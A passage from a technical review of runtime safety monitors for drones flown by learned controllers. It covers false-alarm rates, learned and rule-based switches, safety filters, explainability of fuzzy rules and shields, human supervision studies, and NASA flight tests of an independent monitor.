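Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, about 1 per cent. At ten checks a second, a million checks take about 28 hours of flight, with a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A pilot would soon ignore such a monitor, and a drone that braked at every alarm would make little progress.

In general, if *p* is the share of checks that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

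share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate *f* has to fall to about one in 10,000, roughly the rate of the hazard. Raising the detection rate *d* from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the share of alarms that are correct.

In practice, false alarms come in clusters. A drone flying alongside another might set off its monitor for a minute and then not again for hours. Operators therefore learn more from the number of needless interventions per flight hour than from the error rate per check. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the traffic, so a figure from a crowded simulation will be too high for a quiet suburb.

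### Thresholds, waiting and milder responses

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. In the four-rule fuzzy monitor, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 means that the alarm for a drone 30 metres off its route sounds at 86 metres instead of 110. At 20 metres per second, the alarm comes 1.2 seconds later.

Another remedy is a persistence requirement, under which the monitor acts only after several alarms in a row. If the errors at successive checks are independent and the danger lasts long enough, the effect on the example is dramatic:

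| Alarms required in a row | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.0001% | 99% |

Waiting for three alarms instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, during which the two drones in the earlier head-on encounter get 12 metres closer. The delay is worth accepting to guard against random noise, but waiting doesn't help when a satellite receiver is wrong by the same 50 metres at every check.

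A graded response shortens the delay from each false alarm but does not make false alarms less frequent. Suppose the monitor first slows the drone from 20 to 15 metres per second. The drone then needs 22.5 metres to stop instead of 40, so the backup can start when the other drone is about 82 metres away instead of 100. If the alarm was false, ten seconds at the lower speed delay the drone by 2.5 seconds. A full stop and restart would delay it by about 4 seconds, plus any time spent hovering. The full backup must still be available, because slowing down will not resolve a danger that appears at short range.

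### A readable switch that was learned

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) train a program to learn the rule for switching a drone to its backup system. In their simulation, a conventional autopilot flies a six-rotor drone along a fixed route inside a box of permitted airspace. Random wind pushes the drone out of the box on about a quarter of unmonitored flights. The backup system cuts the motors and opens a parachute, so every false alarm ends a mission.

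The switch loses one point if the drone leaves the box and *α* points for opening the parachute, so opening it is worthwhile roughly when the chance that the drone will leave the box is greater than *α*. With *α* at 0.1, the switch should open the parachute once that chance passes about 10 per cent. The designer sets the balance between safety and completed missions by choosing *α*.

Training was awkward because learning programs normally try actions at random. If the program acted at random on 1 per cent of steps and opened the parachute on half of those, a flight of 500 steps would end early with probability 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 per cent. In the team's first attempts, every flight ended under the parachute. The team then started training from flights that used a simple hand-written rule, which opened the parachute at a set distance from the edge of the box.

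The team varied *α* and the set distance to compare the two rules over a range of alarm rates. The learned switch consistently kept the drone in the box more often than the distance rule did at the same rate of parachute openings. But the learned switch could use speed and wind, which the distance rule ignored. A hand-written rule based on stopping distance would have been a stronger baseline.

Lazarus and colleagues kept the switch simple so that engineers could read and verify it. For each of its two actions, the switch computes a weighted sum of nine quantities, including the distances to the edges, the drone's speed in three directions and the wind, so it has 18 weights in all. A weighted sum can't calculate how fast the drone is approaching the nearest edge, because that requires multiplying the edge's direction by the drone's velocity, not just adding the two.

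Danger was also very common in this test. Suppose a switch opens the parachute on 90 per cent of the flights that need it and 10 per cent of those that do not. Three in four openings are justified if one flight in four needs the parachute, but only about one in 1,100 if one flight in 10,000 needs it.

### A neural network as the switch

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, gave up readability to gain performance. Their motivation was that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but excludes states from which the main controller would have escaped but the backup could not. For example, a backup that can only brake and hover cannot avoid an approaching aircraft that the main controller could sidestep.

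The switch is a neural network that earns a point for every step in which the main controller stays in control. The penalty for a safety violation is meant to outweigh all the points a flight can earn. Points and penalties count for 0.5 per cent less with each step into the future, so a flight can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 points, and a violation at step 400 counts for only 13 per cent of the full penalty. To outweigh 200 points even at that step, the full penalty has to be about 1,500 points.

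The team tested the switch on simulated vehicles that follow a leader. The main and backup controllers were hand-written, so the switch was the only learned part. The team compared the learned switch with a reachability method, which calculated all the positions the vehicle might reach under the main controller and switched to the backup if any was unsafe.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability |
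|---|---|---|
| Car following a car | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle turning in a plane | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 47% | 54% |

*Share of time the main controller kept control, averaged over 100 randomised runs.*

Neither method violated safety in these runs, although reachability did in one separate car-following test. By the 3/*n* bound, 100 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. The mathematical guarantee behind the penalty applies only to the best possible switch, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues conclude that the learned switch was not optimal in the two scenarios where reachability did better.

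On a laptop-class processor, a reachability decision for the four aircraft took 876 milliseconds, which is too slow for a monitor that checks ten times a second. The learned switch took 6 milliseconds.

Keeping the main controller in charge for longer also does not guarantee better performance. When the team instead rewarded the car for holding its position behind the leader, the main controller had control only 6 per cent of the time, but the car followed slightly more closely.

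These gains require a switch with more than 500,000 adjustable numbers, about 35 times as many as in NASA's separation network. An engineer who could assure such a switch could probably assure the NASA network directly, without a monitor. Adding a readable braking check around the learned switch would restore the proof, but it would remove any gain that comes from entering states the backup cannot handle. The 18-number switch is the more promising direction for a safety monitor.

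### Filters that increased mission success

Monitoring doesn't always reduce performance, because a monitor can prevent crashes that would end a mission. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, placed a filter behind a network that uses a depth camera to steer a single drone through clutter. The filter is a control barrier function with no fuzzy rules. Each figure in the table comes from 400 simulated flights among fixed obstacles.

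| Target speed | Flights completed without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

The filter acted in 13 per cent of control steps. Drones did worse at 3 metres per second than at 5, with or without the filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slow drones spend longer near awkward obstacles, and that the filter's correction can cancel a small forward command and leave the drone stuck.

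The *SAGE-LLM* study found a similar benefit when one simulated drone pursued another among obstacles. A language model issues a broad instruction, such as a turn to the left, and a "fuzzy" filter treats it as a cone of possible directions. The filter, which isn't a rule base like the four-rule monitor, calculates how close the drone would come to an obstacle in the worst of those directions. If that distance is too small, a separate safety controller takes over from the pursuit controller.

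A wider cone makes the filter more cautious. Over ten metres of flight, a deviation of 10 degrees moves the drone less than 2 metres sideways, while 60 degrees moves it almost 9. A wide cone therefore includes many obstacles that the drone would never have approached.

The researchers removed the filter, and also a component that retrieves stored tactics for the language model, to see what each contributed:

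| Components | Missions completed | Time steps without danger | Flights without any danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and tactics | 80% | 99.7% | 85% |
| Filter only | 55% | 99.1% | 90% |
| Tactics only | 70% | 97.1% | 45% |
| Neither | 50% | 98.8% | 60% |

Adding the filter raised the completion rate from 50 to 55 per cent without the tactics and from 70 to 80 per cent with them. The paper attributes the filter-only version's lower completion rate to excessive caution, but that version did worse than the full system because it lacked the tactics.

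All the completion rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 flights per row. If so, the difference between 50 and 55 per cent is one flight. The share of flights without any danger rose from 45 to 85 per cent with the tactics, which is better evidence.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that training the controller with safety terms can reduce mission completion more than monitoring does. A controller trained without safety terms completed 92 per cent of its missions, while three trained with them completed 56 to 64 per cent. SAGE-LLM completed 90 per cent and had the fewest dangerous steps, but it also had the language model and the stored tactics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the monitor.

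In both studies the unfiltered system failed often, so the filter had many failures to prevent. Suppose a monitor prevents half of all crashes and spoils 1 per cent of the flights that would have succeeded. The monitor raises the completion rate by about 23 percentage points if 48 per cent of flights crash without it, but lowers the rate by almost 1 point if only one flight in 10,000 does. A drone in commercial service should be much closer to the second case, so these experiments provide little evidence of how a monitor would affect its completion rate.

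### A fuzzy score that calls in the network

*SWIFT-Nav* (Ji, Bamdad and Cruz, 2025) reverses the roles of the simple and learned controllers. The simple controller flies the drone straight towards its goal. Near obstacles, the learned controller takes over and proposes five waypoints for a way around them. This saves computation and keeps the learned controller out of easy stretches, but it puts the untrusted controller in charge when the drone is in most danger. The system uses a fuzzy score to choose when to switch controllers, but the score does not guarantee safety.

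The learned controller takes over only if the nearest obstacle is within a set distance and a fuzzy score of the free space in several directions is also low. Each direction gets a value of 0 if an obstacle is within 2 metres and 1 if there is none within 10 metres, rising linearly in between. The score is the weighted average of these values, with a weight of 1 for directions ahead, 0.5 for the sides and 0.2 for the rear.

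The average can hide a serious danger. Suppose the drone takes measurements in twelve directions, 30 degrees apart. Three point ahead, six to the sides and three to the rear, so the weights total 6.6. If a thin pole stands 2 metres straight ahead and everything else is clear, the score is 5.6/6.6, or 0.85 out of 1. With a threshold below 0.85, the learned controller would not take over, and the simple controller would keep flying towards the pole. Using the smallest margin instead of the average, as Singletary and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

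SWIFT-Nav's rules against rapid switching are useful for other monitors. The system uses different thresholds for entering and leaving the learned mode, changes mode only when the change is indicated at several steps in a row, and keeps each mode for a minimum time. The network also keeps control until the drone has a clear line to its goal. In training without the first three rules, rewards fluctuated widely and drifted downwards.

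This evidence is limited because Ji and colleagues ran the simulation with one random seed, reported no collision rates, and compared against a learned controller that never trained successfully.

A safety monitor would also have to apply the minimum time only to the backup controller. If the learned controller were guaranteed one second of control, a drone at 20 metres per second could fly 20 metres towards another before the monitor was allowed to act. Requiring the backup to stay in control for a second does not create this risk, provided the backup is safe for that long.

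### After control returns

Longer interventions also reduce performance. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated one drone crossing a flat area among ten others that moved without reacting to it. The drone had patchy information, and the direction of its destination was hidden most of the time. Its learned controller therefore had a memory, a set of numbers that it updated at every step.

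During an override, the network's memory keeps updating, but the drone follows manoeuvres that the network did not choose. The team ran each scenario twice, once with an override and once without. They excluded pairs of runs in which either drone collided during the override or within 1.5 seconds of its end, so the results concern problems that arose later.

The longest single interruption mattered more than the total time:

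| Overrides | Total time | Pairs in which only the interrupted flight failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 0.5 s | 2 s | 30% |
| 2 of 1 s | 2 s | 37% |
| 3 of 1 s | 3 s | 35% |
| 1 of 2 s | 2 s | 48% |

Part of the performance loss occurs because the drone is in a different position when the learned controller regains control. To isolate the effect of memory, the team copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown the same scenario undisturbed. The collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent although the drone's position had not changed. Erasing the memory at the end of an override reduced performance further, because the network also lost its stored information about the traffic.

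Telling the network about the override helped. The team built three versions that received two extra inputs, the command the network had proposed and a signal showing whether something else had replaced it. In the main comparison, the share of pairs that collided after the network regained control fell from 15 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. Missions lost because of the override fell from 23 per cent to between 7 and 14 per cent. Performance without interruptions did not decline.

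The standard network had also trained with interruptions, so this training was not enough by itself. The study doesn't include a network trained without interruptions, so it can't show how much this training contributed.

The benefit was smaller when the override responded to danger, as a safety monitor would. In one test, a supervisor reliably took over when another drone came within 2 metres and gave control back once all other drones were more than 3 metres away. The best of the three versions failed about 24 per cent of the missions that would have succeeded without the override, and the worst failed about 47 per cent.

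These results complicate the choice of a release rule, because a latched backup prevents chattering but also produces the long interruptions that did the most harm here. NASA's separation network has no memory, which avoids part of the problem, but a backup could still leave the drone in a position outside the network's training. The monitor should report each takeover to any network that has memory. This does not weaken the monitor's independence, because the signal goes only from the monitor to the network.

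### From one drone to dense traffic

Nearly all these results concern a single drone. SAGE-LLM adds one target, and the ten other drones in Conrad and colleagues' simulation do not react. Miller and colleagues' four-aircraft formation comes closest to traffic, but one central switch controls all four aircraft, and drones from competing companies would not share one.

In traffic, one intervention can cause others. Suppose drones fly along a route at 20 metres per second, 200 metres apart, each with the braking monitor. The leading drone brakes for a false alarm and starts moving again 25 seconds later. By then, at least the next three drones have had to brake as well. Their alarms are correct because each was approaching a stationary drone. In a count of alarms, at least three in four would therefore be correct, even though the false one caused the others.

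If each intervention causes *s* further ones on average, one false alarm leads to 1/(1 − *s*) interventions in total, which is 2 if *s* is 0.5 and 10 if *s* is 0.9. If *s* reaches 1, the disturbance may not die out. The value of *s* probably rises with traffic density, because a drone that turns or stops has more neighbours to disturb.

None of these studies measures *s* for monitors of learned controllers, but related simulations give reason for concern. In the Ohio simulation by Cook and colleagues, approaches per flight hour more than tripled when the separation service was on. The TU Delft group found that some learned controllers caused fewer secondary conflicts than a hand-written method that waits for a predicted loss of separation. A simple backup that acts late may therefore cancel this advantage.

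A useful experiment would replay the same dense traffic with monitors on none, half and all of the drones, and count losses of separation, delays and interventions across the whole airspace. It would also have to include traffic in which real danger is rare. If each drone made one needless stop every ten flight hours, an operator with a single drone would barely notice, but with 200 drones in the air there would be a needless stop every three minutes on average.

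## What the rules explain, and to whom

When a monitor stops a drone, someone may ask why the monitor intervened, why the learned controller had flown the drone there, or why anyone should believe the whole system is safe. Readable rules explain the intervention well, but they don't explain the controller's choice, and they provide only part of the case for safety.

### One alarm, three questions

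Suppose a learned controller has steered a delivery drone 40 metres off its planned route, and another drone is 128 metres away. The four-rule fuzzy monitor described earlier gives a score of 0.61, above its alarm threshold of 0.6. Its log can include a rule trace, which lists the rules that applied and how much each added to the score. In this case, the rule for drones that are off course and near another drone contributed 59 per cent of the score, and the rule for drones that are off course and far from others contributed 26 per cent. If the drone had been on its route, the score would have been 0.36. Anyone with the rules can redo this arithmetic and see why the monitor intervened.

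The trace does not show why the network left the route. The network may have been making room for a third drone, which the four rules do not cover, or it may have turned by mistake because the encounter was unlike anything in its training. The monitor's two measurements, and therefore the trace, would be the same in both cases. The difference matters because in the first case the backup might stop the drone in the third drone's path.

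The trace is limited evidence that the whole system is safe, because it shows only that the monitor followed its rules in one encounter. If the satellite receiver were wrong by 50 metres, for example, the trace would not reveal the error. Proofs about the rules provide further evidence, but they depend on the assumptions described earlier.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe runtime assurance as a white box, whose workings engineers fully know, monitoring a black box. This monitoring makes the system safer but does not make the black box easier to understand.

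### A remote pilot with seconds to act

The best evidence about pilots comes from the F-16, a crewed aircraft whose automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control when the pilot is about to hit the ground. Here the pilot takes the place of the learned controller. According to Hobbs and Li, the system had saved 13 pilots by 2023.

The collision-avoidance system is designed to respond in a way that is always easy to understand: the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up hard. It acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have acted, so it rarely interrupts a pilot who has the situation under control. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. They also had to balance how much information it displays, because too much can distract pilots or lead them to trust the system too much. In one study of the system, a pilot said that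 a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off.

An F-16 pilot therefore gets most of the explanation before the flight, when learning what the backup will do. The same should hold for drones, because nobody can read a rule trace during a two-second encounter. A message such as "Braking: drone ahead" is probably enough, and the degrees of "near" can go in the log. The comparison is imperfect because an F-16 pilot feels the manoeuvre, while a remote pilot may be watching several drones on a screen.

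### People supervising automated drones

A supervisor has minutes rather than seconds to respond. Two doctoral theses from TU Delft report tests of people who supervised simulated drone traffic around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. Conventional route-planning software flew the drones, without a learned controller or fuzzy monitor, so the results apply only indirectly to the systems discussed here.

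Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, asked sixteen drone experts and researchers to keep drones at least a kilometre from crewed aircraft. Each person completed eight five-minute runs and could use eight buttons to add information to the map. The most popular information was the predicted closest approach between a drone and a crewed aircraft. A slider that replayed how the software had searched for a route was among the least popular, and participants opened it in only 8 of the 128 runs. When the software had failed to find a route and participants needed ideas for what to try next, they looked more often at the area it had explored.

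This agrees with Zou's earlier survey, in which air traffic controllers and drone experts considered information about what the drones were doing more useful in normal traffic, and details of the algorithm more useful after a failure. This suggests that a monitor would do better to display "will pass 40 metres away in 9 seconds" than "risk 0.61", with the rule trace one click away.

In simple traffic, 15 of the 16 participants resolved the software's failure. In complex traffic, 11 or 12 did, depending on the route-planning method. Everyone had the same buttons, so the experiment shows which information people used but not whether it helped them.

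In another of Zou's studies, people generally understood the algorithm better as they saw more of its workings. But when the algorithm behaved unexpectedly and the extra detail did not explain why, it could leave them more confused than if they had not seen it.

In Janisch's (2026) study, *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, ten licensed air traffic controllers each supervised three fifteen-minute scenarios. A conflict detection tool coloured a map square red when a drone and a crewed aircraft were due in it at overlapping times. The controllers could then close areas to drones or send commands to individual drones.

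There were 17 losses of separation. In the worst, a surveillance drone came within 46 metres horizontally and 19 feet vertically of an emergency helicopter. The controllers nevertheless rated the safety they achieved as high. On average, they began looking into these conflicts more than two minutes before the loss, so they had noticed the danger. Janisch attributes seven losses to controllers misjudging the distance between aircraft, and four to their reliance on the detection tool, which may have convinced them that they had resolved the conflict when its alarm stopped.

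Seven controllers mostly steered individual drones, while the other three closed larger areas and let the software find routes around them. The first seven had 16 of the 17 losses. The groups are small and the controllers chose their own methods, so the difference is only suggestive. Janisch proposes showing controllers more of the software's reasoning, which might make them less inclined to steer by hand, but adds that software able to resolve conflicts by itself might improve safety more. If that is right, money for a monitor might be better spent on its backup controller than on its explanations.

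### Investigators and certifying engineers

An accident investigator may have months, and needs enough data to run the monitor again. The log should contain the raw measurements with their times, the exact version of the rules and curves, the network's proposed commands and the position of the switch. The investigator can then change one value at a time to find out, for example, whether the alarm would have come sooner if the drone had stayed on its route. The same method works on the network. If moving a third drone in the recorded data makes the network turn right instead of left, its choice depended on that drone. The method is slow, and each answer applies to only one encounter.

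The investigator also needs evidence from outside the monitor, such as ground radar, because a rule trace repeats whatever position the sensors reported.

A certifying engineer needs statements that cover every encounter, such as the proofs described earlier, and a list of their assumptions. Readable rules help mainly by making those statements easier to write and check. The engineer should also see the curves in metres, since a word like "near" has no fixed meaning.

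### When "near" stops meaning near

The four-rule monitor can fairly be called interpretable, but larger fuzzy systems are harder to interpret, partly because so many rules apply at once. If neighbouring curves overlap in pairs, each measurement can belong to two words, so with *n* inputs up to 2*ⁿ* rules contribute to one score: 4 for two inputs, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. If 16 rules contribute equally, each supplies about 6 per cent, so no short list of rules explains the alarm.

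Splitting the system into stages, as in the Cincinnati take-off system, shortens the list but hides information. For example, one stage might combine distance and closing speed into an "urgency", and the next might combine urgency with the distance from the route. A drone hovering very close and a fast one farther off might both have an urgency of 0.6. The final stage could produce the same trace for both, although a supervisor might respond to them differently. Printing the traces of all the stages would show the difference but give the supervisor more to read.

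Automatic tuning, whether by genetic fuzzy trees or any other method that adjusts the curves, can do more damage because it changes what the words mean. Suppose an evolutionary search, rewarded for reducing false alarms, moves the limits of "near" in the four-rule monitor from 50 and 200 metres to 20 and 80. The wording of the rule "if the other drone is near and this one is off course, the risk is 1.0" stays the same, but for a drone on its route the alarm now comes at 29 metres instead of 73, and a drone 85 metres away counts as completely "far".

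In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) propose a German Aerospace Center system that would use fuzzy rules to assign tasks in a drone swarm and reinforcement learning to tune those rules. They acknowledge that tuning may make the system less intuitive even if the rules keep their form.

Özcan and colleagues propose letting the learning program adjust curves and rule weights within set limits, but not rewrite the rules. Its reward would include the consistency of the rules as well as mission performance, and changes would be gradual so that people can review them. They also point out that a fuzzy system's explanation comes from the same rules that produced the decision. A separate program that explains a neural network afterwards may give a plausible but wrong reason.

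Faithful explanations are a real advantage, and limits on the search can work if they are tight. In the four-rule monitor, if the search may move only the outer edge of "near", and only between 150 and 250 metres, the alarm for a drone on its route always comes between 65 and 81 metres. An engineer can approve that range in advance. The combined effect is much harder to calculate when dozens of curves move together. Özcan and colleagues plan to test whether operators understand the tuned rules, but so far the system is a proposal without user results.

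### What "70% explainable" measures

In *Assuring Safe and Efficient Operation of UAV Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Alharbi, Petrunin and Panagiotakopoulos (2023) call their drone airspace adviser "approximately 70% explainable". The adviser, developed at Cranfield University, decides whether a planned flight may use a crowded area or should go elsewhere. It manages capacity and does not monitor a controller in flight. Its rules use sharp rather than fuzzy thresholds.

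Alharbi (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Data Analytics and Machine Learning Approaches*, his doctoral thesis, shows where the figure comes from. The system has five steps, and each gets a score of 0 for a black box, 0.5 for a grey box or 1 for a white box:

| Step | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict congestion | Neural network | 0 |
| Sort it into five levels | Rules | 1 |
| Group crowded points into zones | Clustering program | 0.5 |
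| Calculate each zone's spare capacity | Rules | 1 |
| Admit or redirect the flight | Decision tree | 1 |

The average is 3.5/5, or 70 per cent. It measures how many of the steps the designers consider transparent, not whether anyone understood a decision. It also depends on how they count steps. Dividing the three white-box steps into eight smaller ones would raise the score to 8.5/10, or 85 per cent, with no change to the software.

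The average also doesn't reflect that the later steps all depend on the congestion prediction, the only step that scores 0. In one of the thesis's examples, a zone has congestion of at most 20 per cent and room for 56 more flight paths, so the adviser admits a flight. The reason is clear, but the decision is bad if the network has underestimated the traffic. Alharbi treats all the steps as equally important and suggests that later studies could weight them. Even a weighted average would not be evidence of understanding, so the 70 per cent figure can't support a safety argument.

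A monitor in a runtime assurance system avoids the worst part of this problem. It works from measurements instead of the network's predictions, so a mistake by the network does not make the monitor's explanation wrong.

### Explaining which actions are forbidden

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safety layer that is itself hard to read. This layer, called a shield, gives the learned controller a list of permitted actions at each step and blocks the rest. A shield is normally a table with an entry for every situation but no reasons for the entries.

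The method needs a simplified model of the world, with a finite number of states and a probability for each move between them. For each action *a* in state *s*, it calculates the chance of later breaking the safety rule:

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) × risk(*s*′).

Here *s*′ is a possible next state, and risk(*s*′) is the risk from that state if the controller always takes the safest available action. A state is "safe" if every action has acceptable risk, "critical" if only some do, "dangerous" if none does, and "unsafe" if the violation has already happened. In a dangerous state, the shield permits only the least risky action.

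The explanation then comes in three levels, each a tree that a person can follow from the top. In an example with a vehicle 4 metres from an obstacle:

1. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. Only braking is allowed because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would be 2 metres away at the next step, and even braking would then end in a collision.

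The third level is the most useful addition to a fuzzy rule trace because it shows the consequence of the forbidden action. For the braking drone in the earlier example, it might read, "If the drone holds its speed for another tenth of a second, full braking will stop it at 59 metres, inside the 60-metre limit." A supervisor could act on that explanation, and an investigator could check it.

Rieder and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a grid with holes, on highway driving and on an aircraft that had to taxi along a centreline. They measured explainability by the number of nodes (branching points and end points) in each tree:

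| Test | Size of the shield's table | One tree for everything | Top-level tree | Average second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The gain is large in the complicated cases and absent in the simplest one. A tree with 57 nodes has 29 end points, so if it is well balanced, a person reaches an answer after about five yes-or-no questions. The top-level tree is small but still classifies every state in the model correctly.

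Small trees are probably easier to understand than large tables, but the paper leaves a user study to future work. Readability also depends on people supplying sensible measurements, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. In the grid tests, learning a tree took about two seconds, which would be fast enough for an investigator but too slow for a pilot in a two-second encounter.

Dense traffic would severely test the method, because the number of states multiplies with each added drone. If describing one neighbouring drone takes 1,000 states, describing three takes a billion. Like the fuzzy monitor, the trees explain the safety layer but not the network's choice among the permitted actions. Other researchers have trained decision trees to imitate a network's choices, but such a tree gives a wrong explanation wherever it differs from the network.

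### Testing whether explanations help

No study appears to have shown that explanations from a rule-based monitor improve anyone's decisions in drone traffic, but the research is scattered, so one may exist. The two Delft experiments come closest, but neither compared people with and without explanations.

A proper test would give all the supervisors the same alarms and only some of them the rule traces. It should include alarms based on faulty position data, because a clear explanation may make people more willing to accept a wrong alarm. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) used a similar idea, showing videos of drone missions to online workers and seven people with flying experience and examining how they judged the situation when a drone gave incorrect information.

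Such a test would have to be fairly large. Janisch's controllers had 17 losses of separation in 30 runs. If explanations halved that rate, an experiment would need roughly 80 runs with explanations and 80 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. At three runs each, that would require more than fifty controllers, and probably more than this estimate suggests because a few people accounted for most of the losses.

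## Flight tests and regulatory acceptance

Most results so far come from simulation. In the flight tests closest to the arrangement described here, an independent monitor with readable rules could command a small drone, but the autopilot it monitored was ordinary commercial software with no learned controller. Other flights tested either a monitor of the traffic system's data or safety systems on fighter aircraft.

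### NASA's monitor of a commercial autopilot

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes 115 flights at NASA's Langley Research Center between August 2021 and October 2023. The paper calls the autopilot of the eight-rotor drone "unassured", meaning that it had less evidence of safety than the monitor. The monitor ran on separate onboard computers. In the first 61 flights, it only logged the commands it would have given. In the other 54, a relay let its commands reach the autopilot, and a safety pilot could open the relay at any time to block them.

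| Hazard | When the monitor acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Building or tree | Less than 15 metres (50 feet) away | Hover |
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Poor satellite positioning | Failure limits of 6 satellites and 10 metres of uncertainty | Land immediately |
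| Edge of the permitted area | The drone would fall across the edge if it lost all power | Land immediately |
| Loss of control above people | Depends on likelihood and severity | None, assigned landing point or immediate landing |

For the last hazard, the monitor put the chance of losing control into one of four bands, divided at 1, 10 and 50 per cent. It then predicted where the drone would hit the ground and estimated the chance of a casualty from the number of people there, their shelter and the force of the impact. A sixteen-cell table mapped these two results to a response. The table is easy to read, but it has hard cutoffs where a fuzzy rule would have gradual transitions, so a small change in an estimated chance can change the response.

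When several hazards occurred together, the monitor chose the most urgent response, ranking immediate landing highest and hovering lowest. A separate check then confirmed that the autopilot could carry out the command. This check never had to reject a command in flight, so its ability to do so was tested only in the laboratory.

### Two NASA flights

The test range was empty, so the team added virtual buildings and crowds. It also set a constant wind of 8 metres per second in the monitor, which raised the assumed chance of losing control to at least 10 per cent.

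In flight 97, the monitor twice stopped the drone near a virtual building. Next, the drone approached a dense crowd while close to another building, and the monitor sent it to the assigned landing point instead of making it hover. Finally, the drone was between two buildings with a dense crowd below, and the monitor ordered an immediate landing. The pilot had opened the relay before this event and closed it only after both alarms were active. The event therefore tested the ranking of the responses, but not whether the monitor would have acted in time.

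The immediate landing also shows a weakness in the rules. A controlled descent is better than a fall, but it could still bring a large drone down among the people the rule is meant to protect. The table does not compare landing immediately with flying a little further.

Flight 115 had seven events. The monitor ordered two hovers near buildings, three flights to the assigned landing point because of people below, and one immediate landing because the battery was low. The low battery was real, and the ground operator ended the flight. In the remaining event, also real, the drone's data link to the ground weakened, and the autopilot's own emergency function started a return to a landing point before the monitor acted. So two systems on the same drone could start emergency manoeuvres independently. Ancel and colleagues were already planning to test ways of coordinating such systems, including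 a monitor like theirs and a system that avoids other aircraft.

The pilot normally took over soon after the monitor responded, since the tests were not meant to show how well the autopilot flew afterwards. The tests are good evidence that the monitor detected staged hazards and changed the autopilot's mode, but weaker evidence that the drone would have reached safety.

The main gap is that the backup modes, hovering and landing, were part of the same autopilot that the monitor was watching. If the autopilot sent no heartbeat signal for ten seconds, the monitor counted it as failed but could only respond by sending it a command. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need a separate, highly assured controller.

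The 15-metre rule would also need changing for faster flight. The monitor measured the distance to buildings twice a second, so a drone could fly for half a second between measurements before starting to brake. If it braked at 5 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples, it would need 15 metres to stop from about 10 metres per second, including that half second, and 50 metres from 20 metres per second. None of the hazards involved another aircraft, so the flights did not test separation between aircraft.

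### A monitor of the traffic system's data

A separation monitor depends on the data it receives, and much of that data may come from companies on the ground. In *Security & Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems*, Synborski and Thierry describe a twelve-month, FAA-funded project to monitor those data services. Their company, ResilienX, worked with a traffic service provider, a security company and a drone test organisation in New York State. They planned to start with laboratory tests and progress to live flights. The software did not monitor a learned controller or check individual manoeuvres.

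The team chose 21 indicators, covering the quality of the data, security, the tracking of aircraft and the health of each component. These are some of the targets it set:

| Indicator | Target |
|---|---|
| Records without errors | 99.9% |
| Validation failures detected | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 records |
| Time to update data | Under 1 second |
| Aircraft detected | 90 to 95% |
| Missed aircraft, and false alarms | Under 5% each |
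| Delay in tracking | Under 2 seconds |
| Response to a critical security incident | Under 30 minutes |

These are goals rather than results, and Synborski and Thierry write that more testing with larger data sets is needed. A two-second tracking delay is acceptable for checking whether a drone has left its planned volume, but it would use up all the time available in the head-on encounter described earlier. A ten-minute delivery could end long before anyone responded to a security incident.

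Some of the targets are also poorly matched. Detecting 90 per cent of aircraft means missing 10 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent allowed. Another target permits errors in 10 of every 10,000 records, while a related one permits fewer than one detected failure in the same number. A system that only just met both would detect less than a tenth of its errors. A low number of validation failures can therefore mean either clean data or weak checks.

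The project concluded that a traffic system run by many separate companies is risky because it lacks comprehensive real-time checks, and that it needs a standard monitoring service. ResilienX sells monitoring software, so the conclusion suits its business. The conclusion is still plausible, because a single drone often cannot detect an incorrect position report from the ground.

### Limiting a fighter pilot's commands

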